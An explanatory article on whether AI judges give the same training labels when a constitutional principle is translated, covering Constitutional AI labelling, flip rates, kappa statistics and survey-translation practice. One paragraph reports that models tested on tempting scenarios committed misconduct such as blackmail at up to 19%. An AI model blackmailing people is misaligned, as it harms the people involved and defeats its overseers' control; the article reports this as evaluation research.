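# Do AI judges apply a principle the same way in every language?

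## How an AI judge turns a written principle into a training label

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text. Developers first train a model on a very large body of writing, then train it further to behave as an assistant should. This second phase, called post-training, requires a signal that marks some answers as better than others. The older way to get that signal is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid raters compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer.

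Developers now also give this work to language models, which are then called AI judges. An AI judge receives the answers to compare and a written principle, such as "choose the response that least invades privacy", and returns a verdict, which is recorded as a feedback label. The full set of principles that guides a model's training is its constitution.

People talk to these assistants in many languages, and a principle is easy to translate, but the judge may not return the same labels when given the translation. If the labels differ, the same constitution will train different behaviour depending on which language version is in the judge's prompt, and comparing the two texts would not reveal this.

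### Constitutional AI in 2022

The method goes back to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant without a single human label for harm. Human guidance on harm came only from a short list of principles and a few worked examples. In the first stage a model criticised and rewrote its own answers in the light of those principles, and the researchers trained a model on the rewritten versions. The labels come from the second stage, which ran like this:

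1. The assistant received a prompt, usually one that someone had designed to draw out something harmful, and produced two responses.
2. The researchers' software drew one of sixteen principles at random. One of them asks for the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.
3. The judge received the conversation, the principle and the two responses, laid out as a multiple-choice question with options A and B.
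4. The researchers took the probabilities that the judge assigned to "A" and to "B" and rescaled them to add up to one. If a judge gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.2, the label is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 in favour of A.
5. A further model, the preference model, trained on these labels until it could give any single response a score.
6. In reinforcement learning, the assistant produced new responses, the preference model scored them, and training made high-scoring responses more likely.

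The judge supplied 182,831 comparisons on harmlessness, which the researchers mixed with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. For each of its comparisons, the judge applied one of sixteen principles, drawn at random, so each principle determined roughly 11,400 labels. Mistranslating a single principle would have affected about that many.

Bai and colleagues found that graded labels such as 0.75 worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. A change of language could move a label from 0.75 to 0.55. The judge would still choose A, so counting changed choices would miss the shift, but the preference model would train on a different target. In a variant of the method, the judge wrote out its reasoning before answering, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. The researchers got better results by restricting these probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent, though the resulting labels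 show little more than which response the judge preferred.

Bai and colleagues chose the sixteen principles for convenience in their research. They called the selection "fairly ad hoc" and thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redo it and adapt it to the place where a model would operate.

### Constitutions in training in 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long constitution explaining the reasons behind the behaviour it wants. Anthropic uses this constitution at various stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce training data, including conversations, model answers and rankings of possible responses. Training therefore still includes comparative judging, though Anthropic gives no figure in the announcement for how much of the training depends on it.

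*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways a constitution can shape a model. Anthropic trains Claude on synthetic documents about the constitution, then on example answers to hard questions, then by reinforcement learning. For one set of examples, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant section of the constitution in its prompt. The researchers tested the resulting models on scenarios that tempt a model into misconduct such as blackmail. Leaving out the rewriting step raised the rate of misconduct nineteenfold, to 19%. Because the constitution also shapes the model through these documents and rewritten answers, a judge's inconsistency between languages would affect only part of the constitution's influence.

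Researchers outside Anthropic split the same constitution into 329 criteria that a judge can score one at a time, including criteria on overstating certainty and harsh feedback (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026, *From Constitutions to Control*). For their experiments, they kept the 89 that varied enough among the candidate responses or that they wanted to adjust. A language model scored each response on each criterion and also ranked the responses under the constitution. The researchers used the rankings to estimate each criterion's weight. They then used the weighted total as the reward and trained the model on the highest-scoring response to each prompt.

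Gaebler and colleagues also trained a standard reward model on gender-biased preference labels, and it largely reproduced the bias. Rewards built from separate criteria reproduced much less of it. The experiment concerned gender, but a judge that leans one way in Spanish and another in English would also produce systematically biased labels, and training probably wouldn't average that bias out.

### Pairwise choices, pointwise scores and yes/no verdicts

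*From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of AI judging, writes a judgment in the general form R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, each C is a candidate response and R is the result. The result is typically a pairwise choice when there are two candidates, as in the 2022 method, and a pointwise judgment, often a grade from 1 to 5, when there is one. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how AI judges grade students' mathematics, describes pairwise judging as central to collecting preferences and links pointwise scoring to reward modelling and to grading against set criteria.

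A yes/no verdict also concerns one response, but it records only whether the response meets a criterion or breaks a rule. Guard models, which check responses against a written policy, return verdicts of this type. So did a filter that Kutasov and colleagues used on about 10,000 training transcripts: a judge kept only those in which the assistant had resisted the temptation to misbehave. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, note that yes/no checklists are easy to add up but coarse, and that graded descriptions give finer distinctions. Either sort can feed a reward of the form

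r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where each s is the judge's score on one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight.

Even within a single language, one kind of verdict can't always be reliably converted into another. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), another survey, notes that a judge may grade one answer 5 and another 4 but not prefer the first when comparing them directly. A judge may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

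The type of verdict a judge gives affects what a translation study can find. If a judge grades every response one point lower when the principle is in Spanish, every pointwise score changes, but yes/no verdicts change only for responses near the pass mark. Pairwise choices don't change if they follow the grades, because both responses drop by the same amount. A study of pointwise scores could therefore find the judge inconsistent across languages, while a study of pairwise choices could find the same judge consistent.

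### Where language enters

A principle has usually been reworded before any translator sees it. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the rule "The AI should always avoid sharing personal user data" becomes the judge's instruction "Choose the response that does not disclose any personal information". Both versions are in English, but the second is broader because it covers anyone's personal information, not just users' data. The researchers had a language model convert 185 rules in this way, some of them drawn from statements that members of the public had voted on, and judged that 88.5% of the results needed no correction.

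A small model, Llama-3-8B, then applied the 185 principles to 1,800 conversations. The odds that its choice matched the human choice were 27% higher for principles that name something to seek ("most reliable") than for principles that name something to avoid ("least unreliable"). Wording therefore affects verdicts even within one language, so a translator who turns a negative phrase into a positive one can also change the verdict.

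The user's prompt and the responses being judged can also vary in language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a model that usually answers in the user's language but whose output quality varies by language. A judge scoring real traffic will therefore receive responses in many languages, and those in the model's weaker languages may be worse answers. Researchers who translate a fixed set of English responses deliberately remove this difference in quality. Their results isolate the effect of language but do not reproduce what a judge would receive in deployment.

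The language of the judge's own reasoning is easier to overlook. If the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, it may use the language of the principle, the conversation or the surrounding instructions. Bai and colleagues opened the reasoning with an English cue. Someone who translates only the principle may unintentionally switch the language of the reasoning too, and either change could then explain a different verdict.

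### The consistency requirement

Let p be the principle and x the judged material, made up of a user's prompt and two responses. The judge's verdict is J(p, x). Let T stand for translation into another language. A judge applies the principle consistently if

J(T(p), x) = J(p, x)

A judge applies a principle the same way across languages if translating the principle doesn't change its verdict on the same material. If the judge simply chooses between two responses, it must choose the same one. If it gives graded labels, it must assign the same probability, which is harder to satisfy. Everything else has to stay fixed: the judge, the layout of the question, any worked examples, the language of the reasoning and the order of the two responses. Kyrychenko and colleagues randomised the order because a judge can favour a position.

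T is always one translator's translation. When the equation fails, the failure alone doesn't show whether the translation changed the sentence's meaning or the judge processed a faithful translation differently.

Verdicts may not need to be equal across languages. Shan and Shao argue that respectfulness, for example, depends on language and culture, and they point to the honorific registers of Japanese and Korean. They propose keeping properties like factual accuracy common to all languages while letting criteria such as formality vary. This objection has little force against the equation above, because x is the same English conversation throughout and only the judge's instruction is in another language. An exception would be a developer who wants a Japanese instruction to bring in Japanese norms. That is localisation, and the developer should choose it openly. The objection is much stronger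 when the responses are also in another language. A Japanese response with the wrong honorifics is less respectful than its English original, and a good judge should mark it down.

### Three tests on one example

Studies of AI judges across languages often mix three tests that measure different things. The following example, including the verdicts, is invented. The principle is "choose the response that least invades privacy". A user writes that a neighbour has stopped coming to the weekly card game and asks how to find out whether she is ill. Response A advises asking the neighbour's sister. Response B advises looking through the neighbour's public posts online. Both intrude on her privacy, since A draws a relative into a question about her health and B gathers information without her knowledge. Suppose the judge picks B when everything is in English.

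Suppose we translate only the principle, so the judge receives "Elige la respuesta que menos invada la privacidad" while the conversation stays in English. If the judge now reliably picks A, the cause is the Spanish principle or how the judge handles it. This change is the principle-language effect, and it directly violates the consistency requirement.

**Translating only the judged material.** The principle stays in English, while the question about the neighbour and both pieces of advice are translated into Spanish. The translator's choices include whether the assistant addresses the user as *tú* or *usted*. If the judge switches to A, that is an effect of the response language and doesn't show how the judge would have applied a Spanish principle.

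**Translating both.** Everything is in Spanish, as it might be if a Spanish-speaking team ran the process. If the judge switches to A, the cause could be the principle, the conversation or the combination.

| What changes | Principle | Conversation | Verdict to compare with J(p, x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle only | Spanish | English | J(T(p), x) |
| Judged material only | English | Spanish | J(p, T(x)) |
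| Both | Spanish | Spanish | J(T(p), T(x)) |

Agreement between the all-English and all-Spanish verdicts is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks, because with only two options, a second change reverses the first. Translating the principle may change the verdict from B to A, and translating the conversation as well may change it back to B. The all-Spanish verdict then matches the all-English one, even though the judge broke the consistency requirement when only the principle was translated. The verdict may also stay the same when either one is translated alone but change when both are.

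Running all four combinations, including the English original, avoids the problem and adds a comparison missing from the table, between J(p, T(x)) and J(T(p), T(x)). Both use the Spanish conversation, and only the principle's language differs. A developer with an English constitution and Spanish-speaking users needs this comparison most, because they have to decide whether to translate the constitution for the judge or leave it in English.

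## Measuring agreement between languages

To compare a judge's English and Spanish verdicts, a researcher runs the same N items in both conditions and counts the items whose verdict changes. The flip rate is

F = (items with different verdicts) / N

If 120 of 1,000 verdicts change when the principle is in Spanish, the flip rate F is 12% and the raw agreement, 1 − F, is 88%. AI judges often change a verdict when someone reruns the identical judgment (repeat noise), so the 12% alone doesn't show that the translation had any effect.

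### Repeat noise

Researchers usually try to remove this noise by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. This doesn't fully work on models hosted by a provider. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero to judge pairs of answers to 500 maths and coding prompts. Running the same setup again changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts. The overall score moved by only about a point because the changes mostly cancelled out. These changes hardly matter for comparing two models, but anyone using the verdicts as feedback labels would get a different label for about a fifth of the prompts after a rerun.

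Yorke also replaced the judging criteria with a set that put accuracy first. Outcomes then differed on 26.9% of prompts, which looks like a large effect. But the two setups had repeat noise of 21.2% and 19.3%, and subtracting the average of the two leaves only 6.7 points. The same correction works for languages:

excess = F(English, Spanish) − ½ [R(English) + R(Spanish)]

Here R is the share of verdicts that change when the researcher reruns one condition unchanged. If the judge's probability of giving each verdict is the same in both languages, the excess should average zero. In the example above, repeat noise of 5% in English and 9% in Spanish would average 7%, so the 12% flip rate would leave an excess of 5 points.

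Both languages need their own reruns because the same judge's repeat noise can vary. Yorke's ranged from 2.0% to 21.2% depending on the instructions, and noise can also vary with language. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a study of AI-generated stories in five African communities, compared three identical runs of a judge. The runs agreed on how to categorise passages at rates of 0.89 to 0.91 in four languages, but only 0.76 in Xichangana. Subtracting only the English noise from a Xichangana comparison could therefore overstate the effect of language.

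There is also no standard flip rate that can be taken from one judge and applied to another. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports flip rates from 0.13% to 9.7% when four judges were rerun at temperature zero. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a judge called Luna was run twice on 82 items and gave the same verdict on 71, a flip rate of 13%.

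Most of these flips occur on close calls. Suppose a judge picks response B 60% of the time in both English and Spanish. One run in each language will disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, even though the language makes no difference. Yorke's results fit this pattern. On rerun, the outcome changed for 43.4% of the prompts that GPT-4.1 had scored as exact ties, compared with about 5% of those with the clearest preferences. A test set with many close calls will produce a high flip rate in any language, so flip rates from two studies with different material aren't directly comparable.

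### Answer order

Pairwise choices can also flip because some judges favour whichever response comes first or second. Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) tested this in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, using pairs of responses in 47 language varieties. They compared GPT-6.1 with Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, and Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts instead of writing text. When they swapped the order of the two responses, GPT-6.1 chose the same one on 94.6% of pairs, Jev on 93.2%, and Qwen on only 76.6%.

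The order in which a judge sees two responses can make it look more or less consistent across languages than it is. If the English and Spanish runs present a pair in different orders, a flip caused by the order will look like a flip caused by the language. If both runs always use the same order, a judge that always picks the first response will appear perfectly consistent across languages. Researchers can avoid both problems by running each pair in both orders in every language. They still need the reruns to measure repeat noise, which was almost identical in the two orders (2.86% and 2.89%) in one of Ayyagari's pilot tests.

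### Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa

Raw agreement also depends on how often the judge gives each verdict. A guard model that approves 97% of responses in every language will agree with itself on at least 94% of them, even if its few rejections fall on completely different responses in each language. Kappa corrects for the agreement that such habits would produce by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

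Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept its overall rate of each verdict but assigned the verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Cohen's kappa compares two sets of ratings, such as a judge's verdicts in English and in Telugu. If the judge accepts a share a of the items in English and b in Telugu, then the agreement expected by chance is Pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

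Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters, and here each language counts as one rater. Pₒ becomes the average agreement over all pairs of languages. If the judge accepts an answer in nine of eleven languages and rejects it in two, 37 of the 55 pairs agree, or 67%. Pₑ is calculated from the verdicts pooled across languages. If a share q of these yes/no verdicts are rejections, Pₑ = (1 − q)² + q².

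When one verdict is much more common than the others, kappa can be very low even though raw agreement is high. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give the example of two examiners who inspected the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether each dog was fit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%. Because both passed nearly every dog, chance alone would have produced 86% agreement, and kappa was only 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data to make passes and fails about equally common while keeping the 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. *Measuring agreement among several raters* generalises this paradox and explains that it affects every measure of this type, including Fleiss' kappa.

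AI judges show the same gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges about 350 responses in English and in five translations. On requests such as financial advice, one judge, Command A, gave verdicts on whether the assistant had refused that matched across languages 99.89% of the time. Its chance-corrected agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa, was 0.00. Almost none of these responses were refusals. On requests about violence and other overt harms, where refusals were common, raw agreement was slightly lower at 95.97%, but alpha was 0.91.

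Vishnubhotla and colleagues take the near-zero values as a warning that raw agreement can overstate reliability, and they recommend reporting both figures. That is sensible, though a near-zero value here may only mean that the test had too few refusals to show whether the judge recognises them consistently.

### Fu and Liu's test in 25 languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judges: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Aya-Expanse-32B, which its developers trained specifically for multilingual use. They chose five datasets with parallel versions in several languages, 25 languages in all:

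- XQuAD, 1,191 questions about a passage
- MGSM, 250 maths problems
- WMT23, 196 translations
- WikiLingua, 142 summaries
- XDailyDialog, 996 dialogues, each with a next line to judge

The judge wrote a justification of one or two sentences, then marked the answer "correct" or "incorrect", or graded it from 1 to 5. Fu and Liu calculated Fleiss' kappa across the languages of each dataset and reported an average of about 0.3. The plain mean of the kappas in their results is lower, at 0.24 for correct/incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for grades. The highest kappa was 0.54, for GPT-4o's correct/incorrect verdicts on summaries.

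Grades usually produced lower kappas than yes/no verdicts. Fu and Liu suggest that more options make agreement harder. Fleiss' kappa also ignores the distance between grades, so a 4 in one language and a 5 in another count as a full disagreement, just like a 1 and a 5.

Agreement with English varied a lot by language. For the passage questions, Cohen's kappa between English and either Spanish or German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61, depending on the judge and the type of verdict. For the maths problems, one judge's kappa between English and Telugu was 0.002. Agreement was generally lower for low-resource languages, and Aya's multilingual training didn't prevent this. Larger versions of Qwen weren't reliably more consistent than smaller ones.

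More detailed instructions didn't help much. When Fu and Liu gave GPT-4o specific rules for each grade instead of a general scale, its kappa on the passage questions fell from 0.32 to 0.22. Its average grade also rose from 4.57 to 4.67, so part of the fall in kappa may come from grades bunching at the top of the scale.

Fu and Liu translated only the material being judged. The judge's instructions stayed in English throughout, apart from naming the language of the material. The study therefore measured the effect of the response's language and did not test a translated principle.

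The other feature is that every answer was a reference answer, labeled correct in the dataset. Fu and Liu used only these because parallel wrong answers are hard to obtain. A perfect judge would have marked every answer "correct" in every language, and its kappa would have been undefined, since Pₑ would be 1 and the formula would divide by zero. A nearly perfect judge with a few scattered mistakes would have had a kappa close to 0.

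### What the low kappas conceal

Fu and Liu report kappa and the share of "correct" verdicts, which is enough to recover the raw agreement. With q again the share of rejections, the formula rearranges to

Pₒ = 1 − (1 − κ) × 2q(1 − q)

GPT-3.5 marked 97.67% of the XQuAD answers "correct" and had a kappa of 0.1399. GPT-4o marked only 65.57% of the WikiLingua summaries "correct" and had a kappa of 0.5424. Raw agreement between languages is 1 − (1 − kappa) × 2q(1 − q), where q is the share not marked "correct". This gives about 96% for GPT-3.5 and about 79% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had a much higher kappa, but its verdict changed between languages about five times as often.

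Kappa still shows whether the judge rejects the same items in each language, which raw agreement hides. When an item is rejected in one language, the chance that the judge also rejects it in another, averaged over pairs of languages, is q + κ(1 − q). Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting the equivalent figure for two raters, called negative agreement, alongside kappa. The table applies both formulas to four of the yes/no results. If rejections in different languages were unrelated, the figure in the last column would equal the overall rejection rate.

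| Judge and dataset | Kappa | Raw agreement | Overall rejection rate | Chance of rejection in another language after one rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, XQuAD | 0.14 | 96% | 2% | 16% |
| GPT-4o, XQuAD | 0.37 | 91% | 8% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, WikiLingua | 0.54 | 79% | 34% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3, MGSM | 0.10 | 59% | 36% | 42% |

GPT-3.5 rarely rejected an XQuAD answer, but when it did, it accepted the same answer in another language 84% of the time. This would matter to a developer who uses a judge to filter out bad responses, because which responses are removed would depend largely on the language. Some of this disagreement may be random variation between runs, though. Fu and Liu report no repeat runs, and GPT-3.5's flip rate of about 4% is within the range that Ayyagari found when rerunning other judges with nothing changed.

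Llama's result on the maths problems is much worse, and a shortage of rejections can't explain it, because Llama rejected more than a third of the answers. A rejection in one language raised the chance of a rejection in another only from 36% to 42%. The average kappa of about 0.3 includes some judges that rarely changed their verdicts between languages and others that often did.

### Balanced tests in 2026

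Liu and Fu, working with Fan, removed the imbalance in their 2026 study. They asked the judge about one right and one wrong answer to each of 311 multiple-choice exam questions in 23 languages, again giving the instructions in English.

| Judge | Average agreement with English verdicts | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 97.8% | 0.95 |
| Jev | 93.4% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 0.63 |

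With right and wrong answers equally common, kappa and raw agreement rank the judges in the same order. All three kappas are above the best result from 2025. It is hard to say how much of the increase is due to better models, since the task and the balance of answers also changed, and an exam question with one right option leaves less room for interpretation than a summary. Still, the 2025 average clearly no longer describes the strongest judges. GPT-6.1's flip rate against English was 2.2%, low enough that repeat noise could account for much of it.

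The weaker judges still had trouble with some low-resource languages. Jev's agreement with English fell to 77.5% in Yoruba but was 96.8% in Albanian, which the dataset also classes as low-resource. An average across low-resource languages is therefore a poor estimate of agreement in any one of them.

### How often researchers check judges against people

None of these measures of agreement requires a human verdict. To find out how often researchers obtain one, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed the main archive of language-processing research as of November 2025 and found 33 papers that used AI judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language. Two, including Fu and Liu's, tested only internal consistency, and eight did neither. Three of those eight used judges on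 low-resource languages.

"At least one language" is a weak standard. One of the 23 papers built a judge of dialogue coherence for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Another paper, among the eight with no check, used a judge in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yoruba, and treated its preferences as the correct labels. Fifteen of the 33 papers used judges from a single model family, so they could not show whether a judge from another developer would have disagreed.

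These studies cover judges used for evaluation, and developers may check the judges they use in training more carefully. But the survey shows that there is the least published evidence for the languages in which judges are most likely to fail.

### Agreement without correctness

A judge that makes the same mistakes in every language will have a high Fleiss' kappa. *When Languages Disagree* (2026), a study of ways to improve multilingual judges, therefore reports accuracy alongside kappa, and the two sometimes move in opposite directions. On one set of exam questions, a modified judge was more accurate than the original (58.5% against 56.2%) but less consistent across languages (kappa of 0.50 against 0.55), so a developer choosing by kappa alone would have kept the less accurate original.

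High agreement between reruns also doesn't show that a judge agrees with human annotators. The judge in *Toward Cultural Alignment* had to mark passages in stories and categorise them. Its repeated runs in Hausa agreed on the category at a rate of 0.91, but its exact match with human annotations was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. A looser measure that gives more weight to the type of passage gave 0.46. Some of the gap reflects disagreement among people, since the human annotators agreed with one another less than the judge's runs did.

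When verdicts differ between languages, it also matters which one is right. Liu and colleagues could check this because exam questions have an answer key. In low-resource languages, 10.5% of Jev's verdicts were right in English but wrong in the other language, and 1.4% were the reverse. In most of the 10.5%, Jev accepted a wrong answer that it had rejected in English. For this judge and task, following the English verdict when the two differed would usually have been better.

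There is no such key for "choose the response that least invades privacy". The nearest equivalent is the verdict of people who read the principle in their own language and apply it to the same two responses. In the neighbour example, a judge working in each of the 23 languages might always choose the search through public posts, because English writing on privacy tends to treat such posts as acceptable to search. Its kappa could be 1 even if most Spanish-speaking readers of the principle would choose asking the sister.

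## What translation changes in a principle

A judge's verdict can change in Spanish simply because the Spanish principle means something different from the English one. Survey researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, since they can compare answers from different countries only if the translated questions match. In the European Social Survey, national teams all translate the same English questionnaire, and the survey keeps a record of translations that went wrong. *ESS Round 11 Translation Guidelines* (Dorer, 2022) lists many of them as warnings for the survey's translators.

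### Errors, and words with no equivalent

Some differences are plain mistakes. One country's translators wrote "healthy" where the English had "wealthy", and other countries that shared the language copied the error. Dorer also warns about mistranslating small words. For example, a careless translator can easily change "unemployed and seeking work" to "unemployed or seeking work", so that the question covers many more people. The same mistake in a principle would make it cover many more responses.

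A translation can also be slightly too broad without being obviously wrong. Repke (2024), in *Cross Cultural Questionnaire Design*, describes a survey item on "serious crime" whose Danish wording also covered minor offences. As a result, Danes appeared to be the most tolerant people in the survey. A guard model with a rule about "serious crime" could become stricter in Danish if the translated rule also covered minor offences.

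Value terms are harder to translate because there may be no correct word. Hagerty and Rubinov (2019), in *Global AI Ethics*, reviewed more than 800 academic works in over a dozen languages and note that "fairness" and "privacy" can mean different things in different places. Dorer points out that English "fair" sometimes means "just" and sometimes "equal", and another language will probably need a different word for each. Suppose the principle is to choose the fairer of two responses about dividing a prize, where one recommends equal shares and the other recommends shares in proportion to the work done. A translator who picks the word for "equal" has largely decided that the judge will choose the first response.

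Even a word that looks like an exact match can carry an unwanted association. In the European Values Study, another cross-national survey, Spain's scores on an item about loyalty didn't fit the rest of the Spanish results. Dorer explains that the Spanish word for loyalty also suggested sexual faithfulness.

### Force, politeness and grammatical gender

Constitutions rely heavily on "should" and "must". A Spanish translator would normally write *debería* for "should" and *debe* for "must". Using *debe* for both would turn a recommendation into an obligation. The closest example in the survey guidelines is about answer scales. Dorer tells translators not to replace "extremely" with a word that means "very", because "extremely" marks the end of the scale and "very" leaves room above it. They may use "completely" or "absolutely" instead, but some languages have no adverb that works equally well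 with "good" and "bad".

Like any uniform shift in strictness, a change of force would probably affect grades and yes/no verdicts more than pairwise choices.

Even strong translation models have trouble with levels of politeness. *REALITYTEST* (2026), a UK government study of how people find out whether they are talking to an AI, used Claude Opus 4.6 to translate short scenarios into Mandarin, Hindi, Spanish and French. A French-speaking member of the team found that preliminary translations had lost the conversational register, so the team asked the model for what a native speaker would say instead of a word-for-word version. The Spanish privacy principle involves a similar choice. *Elige* addresses the judge informally and *elija* formally, while English "choose" doesn't mark the difference. The choice shouldn't affect which response invades privacy least, but an experimenter has to pick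 one form and use it throughout.

Grammatical gender can narrow who a text applies to. French uses *satisfait* for a satisfied man and *satisfaite* for a satisfied woman. Dorer cites a more serious case, a survey question about past partners whose grammar in one national version ruled out same-sex couples. A principle about respecting a user's relationship with their partner would protect fewer people if translated that way.

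Sometimes it is easier to change the source text. The European Social Survey used to measure values with descriptions of a person, worded "important to [her/him]" (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, *Revision and Cross-Cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale*, 2025). Men and women received separate versions. The survey's *ESS 2025 Questionnaire (Round 12)* (2026) has a single gender-neutral version, with new wording for every item. A developer could likewise rewrite an English principle before sending it to translators.

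### Local institutions

A sentence can be translated correctly and still not work in another country. One European Social Survey question offers "community or military service" as an answer, but some countries have neither. Dorer tells teams in those countries to ask for permission to drop that answer. Another question asks about wearing a campaign badge or sticker. When a country reported that its people used other political symbols, the survey's organisers told it to name those instead, for example flags or scarves.

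Such changes, which Dorer calls adaptation, are localisation, meaning that someone deliberately changes the content to suit the place. This can happen without a change of language. The United Kingdom and Ireland both use English questionnaires but still have to adapt the source text in places. A translator, by contrast, tries to change only the language. The survey forbids national teams to adapt a question without central approval, because an unannounced change of content would look like a difference in public opinion.

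### Back-translation

In the best-known test of a translation, a second translator puts it back into the original language, and someone compares the result with the source. This appeals to a developer who can't read Telugu, because both texts in the comparison are in English. But it also means that nobody examines the Telugu, which is the method's weakness.

Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, give three German examples:

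- **A fault found.** A phrase about campaigning by charities came back as "election campaigning", so the checker could see that the German was wrong.
- **A fault missed.** "Downhearted and depressed" came back as "low and depressed", which looks fine. The German had *depressiv*, a word closer to the illness than to a low mood.
- **A false alarm.** "A club, society or an association" came back as "an association, a collective or a federation". The English looks different, but the German was acceptable.

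*Assessing the use of back translation* (Behr, 2017) examined the back-translation records of the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. Behr had more people compare the original English with the back-translated English, and had native speakers check the translation itself. The people comparing the English texts didn't consistently find the same faults. Back-translation uncovered some real problems, but it also raised quite a few false alarms and missed many other problems.

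A smooth back-translation can therefore hide a change of meaning. Dept, in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys*, describes a Slovak question about "house burglaries" that left out burglaries of flats. The back-translation would have looked correct because the narrower Slovak word translates back into the same English one. The same could happen to the privacy principle if a translator wrote *intimidad* instead of *privacidad*. Both translate back as "privacy", but *intimidad* is closer to intimate and family life. In the neighbour example, a judge given *intimidad* might object more to asking her sister about her health than to searching her public posts.

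AI translation makes back-translation almost free, but doesn't solve the problem. In *REALITYTEST*, a separate run of the model, with no access to the English, translated all the material back, and one author reviewed the results. Even so, 18.9% of the Chinese group and 13.3% of the Hindi group gave poor ratings for awkward or confusing wording, compared with 6.7% to 9.0% in English, French and Spanish. The English group had read the original text, so some of these complaints have nothing to do with translation, though translation probably contributed to the higher rates in Chinese and Hindi.

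### Committees, experts and pretests

The European Social Survey relies on a committee instead. At least two translators work on the questionnaire, preferably each translating all of it independently. They then go through the versions question by question with a reviewer. An adjudicator settles any remaining disagreements, and the team tries the questions out on speakers of the target language and documents its decisions. The University of Michigan's guidelines for cross-cultural surveys recommend the same procedure. One clear advantage over back-translation is that people who know the target language discuss the translation itself. Two independent versions also expose choices that a lone translator might not notice making. If one translator writes *privacidad* and the other *intimidad*, the committee has to discuss the difference.

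Committees can still pass on mistakes, as the countries that copied "healthy" did. The survey's translators are also instructed to reproduce weaknesses in the English, because a question improved in one country would no longer match the versions used in the others. Evidence that committees produce better translations is more limited than their reputation suggests. Behr and Hanke cite a 2015 experiment on a health questionnaire in which an expert committee helped but back-translation did not. In 2019 they were still planning their own comparison because few data existed.

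Subject experts catch errors that linguists may miss, such as a mention of a drug that isn't sold in the country. But experts who receive a finished text tend to approve it.

Pretesting shows how ordinary speakers understand the text. Behr (2015), in *Translating Answers to Open-ended Survey Questions*, describes a study in which researchers asked people in six countries what "civil disobedience" meant. People mentioned violence and destruction mainly in Canada and the United States, and this reading significantly affected how people there answered the survey question. Back-translation couldn't have revealed this, since many of these people had answered in English.

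The problems a pretest reveals depend on its questions. In *REALITYTEST*, only 2.2% of the scenarios' ratings for ease of understanding were low, with no significant difference between languages. The problems in Chinese and Hindi appeared only when the researchers asked about wording. Speakers who see only the translation also can't tell that it departs from the source, so a Danish pretest participant could have understood the crime item without knowing that it differed from the original.

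All these methods test how people interpret a sentence. An AI judge may interpret it differently, so a developer with a sound translation still has to test the judge on it.

### JHealthBench-L

Judges grade medical advice with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which physicians wrote scoring criteria. Each criterion adds points for something a response should contain or deducts them for an error, and the judge decides whether the response meets it. Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, had an AI model estimate how much of HealthBench would apply in Japan. The model classed 82.1% of the scenarios as directly applicable, but it classed their criteria that way in only 39.1% of cases. This suggests that the standards for a good answer vary more between countries than the health questions people ask.

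In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) measured what this does to a judge's verdicts. GPT-5.5 translated 79 consultations and their 1,030 criteria directly into Japanese. It then searched Japanese medical sources and drafted a localised version. For every criterion, a specialist physician chose the translation or the draft, rewrote the text, or deleted the criterion. Two other physicians reviewed the result. The final localised version has 1,022 criteria, of which 772 are worded differently from the translation and 240 are identical to it.

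Many changes only replaced an American helpline or blood-pressure guideline with a Japanese one. Others required new content in the criterion. In a pilot case about cough syrup, replacing only the drug's name would have penalised a correct statement, because the Japanese product has different ingredients.

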